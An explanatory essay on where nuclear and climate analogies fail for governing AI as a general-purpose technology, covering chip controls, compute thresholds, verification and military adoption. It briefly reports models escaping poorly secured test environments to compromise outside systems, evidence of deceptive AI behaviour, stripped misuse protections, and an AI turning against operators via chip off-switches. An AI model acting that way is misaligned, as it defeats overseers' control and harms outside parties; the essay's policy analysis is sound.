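# Where nuclear and climate analogies fail for AI as a general-purpose technology

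## The two comparisons and the meaning of "general-purpose technology"

People who want international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often take the control of nuclear weapons and the response to climate change as precedents. Both deal with dangers that cross borders, and both produced treaties and standing institutions that look ready to copy. Economists usually class AI with steam power, electricity and computing as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that makes other inventions possible. The choice of comparison matters because each implies a different goal. Nuclear treaties are meant to limit how many countries have a weapon, and climate treaties are meant to cut a pollutant, whereas governments have generally wanted electricity and computers to spread.

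### How the comparisons entered AI policy

Both comparisons reached governments in 2023, within months of the release of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. On 22 May, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. Under the proposal, an international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing resources. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit deployment.

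Eight days later, the Center for AI Safety published the best-known document of the debate, a single sentence that called preventing human extinction by AI "a global priority" alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though Meta's leaders did not sign.

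That sentence compares the size of several dangers without proposing a treaty or inspectors. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, came closer to a policy argument when he said that the world had cooperated successfully against nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort, but the same effort can take a different form. Critics have attacked the claim about the danger together with the claim about how to control it. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, wrote that no hard scientific evidence yet showed an existential risk from AI, and that nuclear methods would not work on it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* likewise finds the routes to catastrophe less clear for AI than for nuclear technology. The two objections are independent, since someone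 can think the stakes are comparable and still expect inspectors to fail.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). A month later Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, added the international civil aviation body and the UN climate panel as templates. He also gave three reasons why governing AI would be hard: powerful models were already in public hands, AI tools can cross the world and leave very little trace, and private companies lead the field to a degree with few parallels in other strategic technologies. Versions of an "IAEA for AI" differ, but Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, considers access a key ingredient. Inspectors would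 know where the biggest data centres are, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium, and could check that chips do not go missing and that nobody carries a model out on a thumb drive.

The climate comparison has produced softer proposals. In October 2023, Suleyman and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt argued in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) that lawmakers did not understand AI well enough to regulate it. They said lawmakers needed an independent body, like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), to tell them which models existed, what those models could do and where they might be in three years. Days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out design principles, one of which was that the panel should avoid acquiring regulatory or policymaking authority.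 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was a co-author. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also wanted an IPCC-like body and, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, thought AI risk should be taken as seriously as the climate. Afina and Lewis, who had doubts about the nuclear model, also preferred the IPCC as a model.

Both comparisons are still in use. In September 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The next day, *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before. The climate model has been put into practice in the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which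 first met in March 2026. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations) discusses the panel alongside the UN's experience with climate change and biodiversity. When the panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July, its co-chair, Bengio, spoke of growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026), which Afina and Lewis did not have in 2023.

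Rafael Grossi, one of the sceptics, heads the IAEA, the institution that others want to copy. He told RIA Novosti (*Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026) that he doubted anyone could govern what happens in Russia, China and the United States as a whole. He preferred some common criteria and minimum guarantees worked out with the leading companies.

### What the nuclear and climate regimes do

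Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and in return gets access to civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses and runs the safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections that check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Afina and Lewis judge its record extraordinarily good, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, though they concede that detection did not make North Korea change course. They wrote before the Israeli and US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The agency can inspect only where a state lets it in, and after the strikes Iran's parliament suspended cooperation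 and inspections there stopped, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

The IPCC, which two UN bodies set up in 1988, has scientists assess published research on climate change, its effects and the possible responses, but does no research of its own. Member governments approve the summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. States make their promises separately, under the Paris Agreement of 2015. Each sets its own target for cutting emissions, reports on progress and submits a new target every five years, with the shared aim of holding warming well below 2°C. States are legally required to submit targets and report on progress, but not to meet the targets, and there is no penalty for missing them.

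The 2023 proposals for AI governance used the IAEA and the IPCC as models but discussed the nuclear and climate treaties much less. This gap matters because IAEA inspectors check compliance with a promise most states have made not to build nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would need a comparable promise before its findings meant anything.

### Compute, weights and models

The AI systems at issue are mostly large models, programs that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer, as older software does. In training, computers process enormous quantities of text, images or code and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training and running a model both take compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. The largest training runs need whole data centres, but the finished weights are a file, and anyone who has a copy can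 run the model.

How the developer handles that file matters a good deal for policy. OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models on its own servers and customers send in requests, so the company can refuse some of them, keep records and withdraw the model altogether. A developer can instead publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, and newer models soon overtake it. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observed that anyone could already download many models only a generation behind the frontier.

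### The three marks of a general-purpose technology

The standard definition comes from *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), which describes the technologies of an era as a tree, with a few basic ones at the top and the many industries that use them below. Some economic historians doubt that the category is precise enough to support strong conclusions, but its three criteria make a useful checklist.

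A general-purpose technology is first of all pervasive, meaning that it performs a generic function that a large share of products and production processes need. For the steam engine and later the electric motor, that function is continuous rotary motion. Few people would have guessed how many jobs could use it. Sewing, polishing and cutting were often done by hand, and mechanising them made sense only once engines and motors delivered rotary motion cheaply enough. Electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the installed horsepower in US manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century and over 80 per cent by 1930. The generic function of AI is harder to name, though "turning a request and a body of data into text, code or a decision" comes close. Klyman and Piliero warn that a system that helps scientists synthesise drug compounds could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins, and that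 a tool for business emails can just as easily write disinformation. Their examples of misuse also illustrate pervasiveness.

A general-purpose technology also keeps improving. Over the first three decades of the century, electric power became steadily cheaper and motors more efficient, and motors spread as their price and performance improved. AI has followed the same pattern so far. Klyman and Piliero argue that AI differs from nuclear weapons partly because its cost is falling rapidly and its advantages do not level off.

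The last mark, innovation in the sectors that use the technology, accounts for most of the technology's economic effect. A steam engine drove a factory through shafts and belts, so managers had to group machines near the engine according to the power they drew. Small electric motors made it worthwhile to redesign the factory, because each machine could go wherever the flow of work required. Much of the gain in productivity came from these new layouts, in addition to the gain from cheaper power. An AI equivalent would be a hospital that reorganises how it reads scans, or a drug company that redesigns its laboratory around candidate compounds from a model. User counts cannot show whether AI has this mark, because a firm may use AI every day and change nothing else.

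Nuclear weapons have none of these features, and no industry uses them as an input. Carbon dioxide is a by-product that most emitters would gladly do without if they could get the energy at the same price, whereas AI is the product its users want.

### Why such technologies come "too little, too late"

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's main result is that markets tend to underinvest in general-purpose technologies. The supplier decides how much to spend on improving the technology, and each user industry decides how much to spend on its own research. Write *z* for the quality of the technology, *T* for the technical level of a user, and π(*z*, *T*) for what the user gains before paying for its research. The assumption that drives the result is

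∂²π/∂*z*∂*T* > 0.

A better technology and the user's own research each make the other more valuable. The technology's developer and its user therefore each invest more when they expect more from the other, but each counts only its own share of the gain when deciding how much to invest.

An invented example shows how two organizations can each decline to invest even though they would gain jointly if both did. A supplier can improve a model for $6 million, and a hospital group can rebuild its record-keeping around the model for another $6 million. Either investment alone creates $4 million of value, both together create $15 million, and the price splits the value evenly. If both invest, they are $3 million better off in total. But if the supplier invests, the hospital group gains $1.5 million by investing too and $2 million by not investing, so it does not invest. The supplier would then lose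 $4 million, so it does not invest either. No other fixed split would lead both to invest. Once one side has invested, the other's investment adds $11 million of value, so each side would need at least six elevenths of the value to cover its cost, and those two shares add up to more than the whole.

The general model has the same difficulty with prices. If the supplier charges only its production cost, users have the right incentive to innovate, but the supplier earns nothing from improving its product. If it could charge every user exactly what the technology was worth, users would gain nothing from their own research. At prices in between, both sides have too little incentive to innovate. Users also benefit from each other's innovations. When one industry finds a new application, the market grows, the supplier invests more, and every other industry gets a better product. Economists call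 such effects externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people other than those who decide on an activity. The "late" in the phrase comes largely from poor foresight. Users hold back when they cannot tell what the supplier will offer in a few years, as does the supplier when it cannot tell what users will build.

Binding contracts between the supplier and users could in principle fix much of this, if the parties could foresee enough to write them and courts could enforce them. The proof also assumes, roughly, that the supplier's share of the total gain does not grow with quality. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg think this is plausible but do not show that it must hold. The model's larger limitation for AI is that it leaves out harmful uses. Hospitals may adopt AI too slowly while fraudsters adopt it too fast, and heavy spending by AI companies does not rule out slow adoption by hospitals.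 Still, if the model is even roughly right, a policy that restrains all uses of AI does a kind of harm that restraint on warheads never did, because it deepens a shortfall that markets already produce.

### When a lesson transfers

Klyman and Piliero list ten similarities and ten differences between nuclear weapons and AI. A tally like that settles little, because some of the entries have nothing to do with why nuclear policy worked. For instance, AI can resemble human intelligence, but that doesn't affect whether an inspector can find a centrifuge. It is better to start with the policy, identify the feature of the original case that made it work, and ask whether AI has that feature or something else that serves the same purpose. If it does, the lesson transfers, however different the two technologies are in other ways. If it doesn't, there is a disanalogy, meaning a difference that prevents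 a lesson from one case from applying to the other.

Reactor licensing is a simple test case. Klyman and Piliero recall that Altman has suggested an AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must license any commercial power reactor before a company can run it in the United States. Licensing works there partly because a reactor is a large fixed installation that takes years to build, so the regulator knows where each one is and who is responsible for it. The reactor also stays under the operator's control, so the regulator can address the hazard by ordering the operator to shut it down. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, and can calculate whether a design would withstand them.

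A frontier model on its developer's own servers is fairly easy to locate, since training it takes a large data centre and few companies can afford one. The developer can also switch the model off. Control over it is still weaker than control over a reactor. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes cases in which models bypassed poorly secured test environments and compromised outside systems. A regulator can refuse permission to release an open-weight model, but once people have downloaded it, revoking the developer's licence doesn't affect their copies.

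How AI models fail is poorly understood, whether the models are open or closed. Bengio said in July 2026, in the statement that Xinhua reported, that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. An AI licensing office would have no equivalent of the coolant calculation. It might rely on trials instead, as drug regulators do for medicines whose workings nobody fully understands. Afina and Lewis suggest the US Food and Drug Administration as a model, with staged release, audits and risk assessments. So the lesson from reactors probably holds for frontier models that stay with their developers, provided that testing can replace engineering calculation, but it fails for open-weight models after release. OpenAI also wanted to exempt models below a significant capability threshold from licences and audits.

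Other differences do not affect the comparison with reactor licensing. Models contain no uranium, but a reactor licence works through the site and its operator. Private companies lead in AI, but they also own most American reactors, and the commission still licenses them. Private ownership may matter a great deal, however, for lessons from arms control, because the governments that signed the treaties owned the weapons themselves.

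## Fissile material and AI chips as points of control

Nuclear arms control works mainly by restricting materials, because designing and assembling a bomb is easier than getting the plutonium or highly enriched uranium it needs. Both materials are rare, hard to make and radioactive, so inspectors can track them unusually well. They are also what economists call excludable, meaning that their holders can keep others from using them. Proposals to govern AI the same way depend on finding an excludable input, and the usual candidate is the specialised chip.

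### How nuclear control works through materials

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and only uranium-235 readily sustains a chain reaction. Mills concentrate the ore into a powder called yellowcake, chemical plants turn the powder into a gas, and centrifuges spin the gas to raise the share of uranium-235, which is called enrichment. Most power reactors need only a few per cent uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium at 20 per cent or more as highly enriched, and the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can make weapon material if the operator rearranges them. Reactors make plutonium as a by-product when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and reprocessing plants separate it from the spent fuel. As Klyman and Piliero point out, a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The United States can therefore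 supply partners with fuel on condition that they do not enrich uranium.

Inspectors judge the seriousness of missing nuclear material against a "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount from which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, the threshold is 75 kilograms of contained uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would have to enrich the material further.

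These figures are partly political. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, corrects the common belief that they are the minimum amounts needed for a bomb. Moore also notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because the department makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, the agency, which is already short of money, would have to inspect about twice as often.

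The frequency of inspection also depends on how quickly a state could turn diverted material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

Between inspections, plants keep accounts. The operator measures the stock at the start of a period (PB), adds what came in (X), subtracts what went out (Y), and compares the result with the stock measured at the end (PE). The difference is the material unaccounted for:

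MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

A hypothetical reprocessing plant starts with 50 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800, ships 790 and finds 54 at the end. It should have 60 kilograms, so 6 are missing. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 per cent at such plants, which is roughly 8 kilograms here. The missing 6 could therefore be measurement error, or they could be most of a significant quantity diverted to make weapons. At a reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies, the missing amount should be zero.

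Because accounts alone can't settle such cases, inspectors also put seals on containers, install cameras, check that the building matches its declared design, and measure random samples. They aim for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), a history of these methods.

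All of this applies to sites that a state has declared. Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret facilities, some of them next to buildings that inspectors visited, and outsiders learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country that signs it and swab surfaces for nuclear particles. Inspectors still depend heavily on national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look. Baker finds no known major failure under the strengthened system, whereas the older one repeatedly missed secret facilities.

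### AI's inputs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for controlling AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They rated AI's four inputs, and the trained model that results, on how easy each is to withhold, count and detect.

| | Withhold | Count | Detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High | High | High |
| Data | Medium | Medium | Low |
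| Methods (algorithms) | Low | Medium | Low |
| People | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Finished weights | Medium | Low | Low |

Chips are a good point of control because they are physical. Whoever holds a chip can unplug it or refuse to rent it out, and two users can't use the same computing power at the same time. Chips also have measurable speed and memory, so a regulator can add up a company's computing capacity. A large cluster is hard to hide because 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, though an owner could put the cluster underground or inside another industrial site.

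The supply chain for AI chips is also very narrow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Data and methods are much harder to withhold. A company can keep a dataset or a training technique private, but once it is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm. A regulator can measure the size of a dataset but would struggle to find every copy, and a new training method may be a few lines of code on a private server. Leading developers now publish less about their methods, which slows the spread, but they do so by choice,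 and a rival may find the same method independently.

Governments can refuse visas to researchers or restrict whom they work for, though civil liberties rightly limit these powers. Researchers are fairly easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of what they can build, and Sastry and colleagues doubt that citation counts would help much.

The weights of a trained model have the weakest nuclear parallel. A developer can guard them about as well as any other valuable file, so spies or hackers may get them. Once the weights are out, outsiders cannot easily tell which computers are running a copy. Published bomb designs have done less damage to non-proliferation because a reader still has to find the plutonium, whereas someone who downloads weights skips the expensive training. The downloader can also remove the protections against misuse, as researchers did to Meta's Llama 2 Chat with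 a single graphics chip and $200.

### Can chips do the work of uranium?

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI has no excludable input equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get without them.

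They consider compute the closest equivalent to fissile material, but expect control over it to be incomplete and temporary. Smugglers have reportedly taken advanced Nvidia chips into China on a large scale. Chinese firms can eventually learn to make what TSMC and ASML make, and export controls increase their financial incentive to try. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If open-weight models are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states have less reason to stockpile controlled chips.

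North Korea built up its nuclear programme partly through illegal procurement networks, so chip smuggling alone doesn't invalidate the comparison. The stronger objection is that every bomb contains its own fissile material, so a state that wants a hundred bombs needs roughly a hundred times as much as for one. An AI developer needs a large cluster only once, to train the model, and each copy then needs perhaps a few dozen chips to run. Sastry and colleagues accept that the analogy is inexact here. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it processes the raw material, which for AI is data that anyone can copy.

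The case for chip control is weaker because withholding chips can't prevent a small group from using a copied model. But a government can still limit how widely an adversary uses the model, because running it for millions of people takes a great deal of hardware. Amazon's cloud business estimated that running models, as opposed to training them, made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. A government that withholds chips can also decide who trains the next frontier model, as long as training one still takes a very large cluster.

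Sastry and colleagues describe how governments could use compute to regulate AI. An international registry could follow chips from the factory to the data centre. Cloud companies could report customers who rent enough for a large training run. In extreme cases, chips could carry a digital licence and slow down or stop when it expires. They disagree about which of these measures are desirable, and they warn that hackers, or an AI system acting against its operators, could use a remote off-switch to attack the computers it is meant to control.

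Others have proposed treaties based on the same idea. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case and finds that those adapting non-proliferation concentrate on the chip supply chain. Under one of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly deny key inputs to non-members. Critics object that a club of advanced countries would deepen global inequality, an objection they also make to the nuclear regime.

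Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several limits of hardware control. Some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Training may also become easier to split among many smaller sites. Monitoring computers threatens privacy, and a state that decides who gets compute could abuse that power. They conclude that compute controls may mostly affect when others get a capability and who gets it first, which gives society time to prepare. Horowitz and Kahn likewise say that export controls gain time, so the two sides are closer than the title of the 2025 article suggests. They differ mainly over whether the extra time justifies a nuclear-style regime.

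### Checking what the chips are doing

Highly enriched uranium at an undeclared site is strong evidence of a weapons programme. Inspectors could infer much less from a hall full of AI chips, because the same hardware can forecast the weather, serve a chatbot or train a frontier model. Counting the chips would therefore be only the start of an inspection.

Baker considers a way to verify that large training runs follow agreed rules. Manufacturers would build a verification mechanism into advanced chips, such as a tamper-evident log of their activity, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were present and the mechanisms intact. Baker argues that, with preparation, the main obstacles would be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. Data-centre owners would fear spies, for instance, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their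 nuclear missile bases were. By rough calculations, the direct cost of inspections would be no more than states already agree to pay for nuclear safeguards, on which the IAEA planned to spend about $150 million in 2022.

Baker's optimism depends on two preparations. Engineers must develop a method of checking chips that is secure and affordable and that protects private data, and states must set up an initial system, however incomplete, with legal powers that they can extend later. Baker bases the second condition on nuclear history, in which all the strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones and the IAEA got much wider access only after the shock of Iraq. Baker also limits the claim to training on very large numbers of specialised chips, and grants that governments may accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons because they have given AI lower priority.

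Chips would be easier to account for than the bulk plutonium in a reprocessing plant. Like a reactor's fuel assemblies, each chip is a separate item that can carry a serial number, so an honest account should balance without the allowance of several kilograms that bulk plutonium needs for measurement error. Secret sites would be harder to find, because chips give off no radiation for a border detector to pick up, and an emptied data centre leaves nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors collect on a cloth. An AI inspectorate would therefore depend even more than the IAEA does on sales records, power consumption and tips from intelligence agencies.

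### What has leaked so far

The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so there is some evidence of how well chip controls work. By early 2024, Sastry and colleagues had listed three ways around the restrictions: smuggling, buying chips just below the controlled grade, and renting controlled chips through the cloud. Reports show that smuggling happens, but because it is covert, nobody has a reliable count of the chips involved.

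Renting chips is the harder problem in principle. A country can pay a foreign plant to enrich uranium, but the enriched uranium must then be shipped across a border. A Chinese laboratory that trains a model on Nvidia chips in an overseas data centre imports no hardware and can download the model's weights. To stop that, officials would have to identify a data centre's customers as well as track the chips.

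The larger gap in chip export controls is that they cannot recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. The research group Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on an index that combines many tests of ability. From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate, from October 2025, of around three months.

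The lag between open-weight and closed models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for questions they have seen, so public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is somewhat wider in cyber capability, where misuse is an immediate worry. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a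 company network, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber at its release, though still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

A lag of several months is still useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without protections against misuse. But it is short compared with the time organisations often take to update their software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The lag also exists partly because some developers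 keep their weights private. If a leading company published the weights of its best model, the lag would fall to zero regardless of chip controls.

### Why a fixed compute threshold loses force

Many proposals require developers to report a training run, or get approval for it, once it passes a set number of operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations for most models, above any run known at the time, and at 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. A compute threshold resembles the significant quantity used for nuclear material, but it becomes outdated far faster. The IAEA has kept that quantity at 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium since 1980. Some critics think a skilled designer could build a weapon with between an eighth and a half of the official quantities, but every design requires some fissile material.

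Training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated from models released between 2012 and 2023 that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. Suppose that a certain dangerous ability took exactly 10²⁶ operations when the order set its threshold. After *t* months, a developer would need

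C(*t*) = 10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/8)

operations to reproduce it. That is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ after one year, 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two and 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three. By then a developer could build the same model with less than a twentieth of the compute that triggers a report. If the requirement halved only every fourteen months, it would still have fallen about sixfold, and at five months about 150-fold. Sastry and colleagues put the price of 10²⁶ operations at no less than $100 million when they wrote. At unchanged chip prices, the run in the third year would cost about $4.4 million.

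Actual models show the same drift. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2023 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and it scores 126 on the group's capability index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴, a little over a quarter as many, and scores 148. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5. Better training methods may not explain the whole difference, since developers can also train a model on the answers of a more capable one or let it work longer on each question.

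Training compute can be a poor guide to capability even among models of the same age. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out a month apart in 2025. Epoch's speculative estimates put Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ operations and GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵, so only Grok 4 would have crossed the executive order's threshold, but their scores are close, with GPT-5 slightly ahead.

How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If regulators want to see the most capable models first, a high threshold may keep working, because developers at the frontier have generally used more compute with each generation. If they want to keep a particular ability out of reach, such as help with designing a pathogen, the threshold fails once that ability takes less compute to achieve, even if it still covers the most capable models. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. Regulators could lower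 the threshold at each review, but to keep pace with the example above, they would have to cover training runs costing a few million dollars by the third year. That would bring in many start-ups, which the original threshold was high enough to exempt.

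## Strategic value and deterrence

Nuclear inspectors can work with a fixed quantity of material because they want to prevent a specific event, a state's first bomb. Once a state has a bomb, it is much harder to attack or coerce. AI has no obvious equivalent threshold, since each model is somewhat better than the last and armed forces adopt AI one task at a time. Defence analyst Iskander Rehman points out in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that the bomb's effects on Hiroshima and Nagasaki were immediately visible, while even a very powerful AI might not change much overnight. The lack of a clear threshold makes deterrence harder, as well as arms control, because deterrence works best when each side knows which step the other will not tolerate.

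### How sharp the nuclear threshold was

Nuclear weapons also gained strategic value gradually, at least for the first two decades. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. In 1952 the United States tested a thermonuclear device, which uses a fission bomb to set off the fusion of hydrogen. It was roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb but far too heavy for any aircraft to carry.

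The political scientist James Fearon thinks the nuclear revolution lay in the ability to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, rather than in explosive power. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) draws this view from the strategist Thomas Schelling. For that ability, a state needs a bomb, a way to deliver it, and enough weapons that would survive a surprise attack, which strategists call a secure second strike. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 but no intercontinental missile until 1957, so for years it had the bomb but could not be sure of reaching American cities. The first American submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol only in 1960.

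It is also unclear when a country becomes a nuclear power. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, called it peaceful, and did not declare itself a nuclear-armed state until it tested weapons in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Japan has none, but it has tonnes of separated plutonium and the engineers to use it. By mid-2025 Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, but as far as inspectors could tell it had not built a bomb. Israel and the United States attacked anyway, so in that case merely being close to a weapon had large consequences.

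The nuclear threshold lies nearer to a secure ability to retaliate after an attack than to the first test. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Before 1945, a determined major power could have overrun such a country unless another major power protected it. Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion, and that the thousands of extra warheads in the American arsenal do not change this. Fearon compares war between major powers in the past to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. Conflict between nuclear powers, on this account, is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war.

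Nuclear weapons give a state one main capability, destroying an invader's cities even while losing on the battlefield. Once a state is fairly sure it can do this, more warheads add little. AI, by contrast, improves targeting, logistics, intelligence and weapons design separately, and nobody has identified a level beyond which further improvement stops mattering.

### How electricity changed armies and navies

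*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe 2021) gives the fullest account of why AI's military value might build up slowly. Ding and Dafoe criticize scholars of military innovation for mostly studying narrow technologies, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, and then treating AI as another of these. A review of 60 cases of military innovation did not mention electricity.

Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology strengthens armed forces through many applications, most of them unforeseen. It also makes industry more productive, so factories can produce more weapons. The largest effects take decades because users need new skills, new equipment and often a new chain of command. Armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology gain the most, an idea they call the industrial dependency hypothesis.

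Fission gave armed forces bombs and ship reactors, though Ding and Dafoe leave out the reactors. A state can maintain a strong nuclear arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry. Whether a navy adopts a single innovation like the aircraft carrier depends largely on its money, its tactics and how well its organisation can absorb the change. Those factors differ between electrical devices such as searchlights and radios, so Ding and Dafoe expect the civilian industrial base to matter more for electricity as a whole.

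The evidence from electricity runs from the 1870s to the Second World War. Armies and navies first used electricity for searchlights, telegraphs and firing guns. By 1914, about half of the British battle fleet could fire its guns together from a single trigger. Magazines had predicted electric rays that would destroy whole armies. But Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use. The US Navy took about fifteen years to integrate radio fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. Radar uses a property of radio waves that Heinrich Hertz discovered in 1888, but it became important only in the Second World War, when radar and radar countermeasures took $128 million of the $457 million budget of America's wartime research office.

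The evidence on industry is weaker. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap and plentiful electricity for this growth, but the government's orders, money and labour also grew enormously, and the figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

To test the industrial dependency hypothesis, Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia. In 1914 the Germans captured 100,000 Russian soldiers at Tannenberg after listening to marching orders that the Russians lacked the equipment and skills to encrypt. One of the two main Russian armies there had 25 telephones. The Russian military had tried hard to electrify. It sponsored research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, and Japan sent officers to study its electric mines. But Russia had no leading electrical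 companies, and it could not replace the foreign components that stopped arriving during the war.

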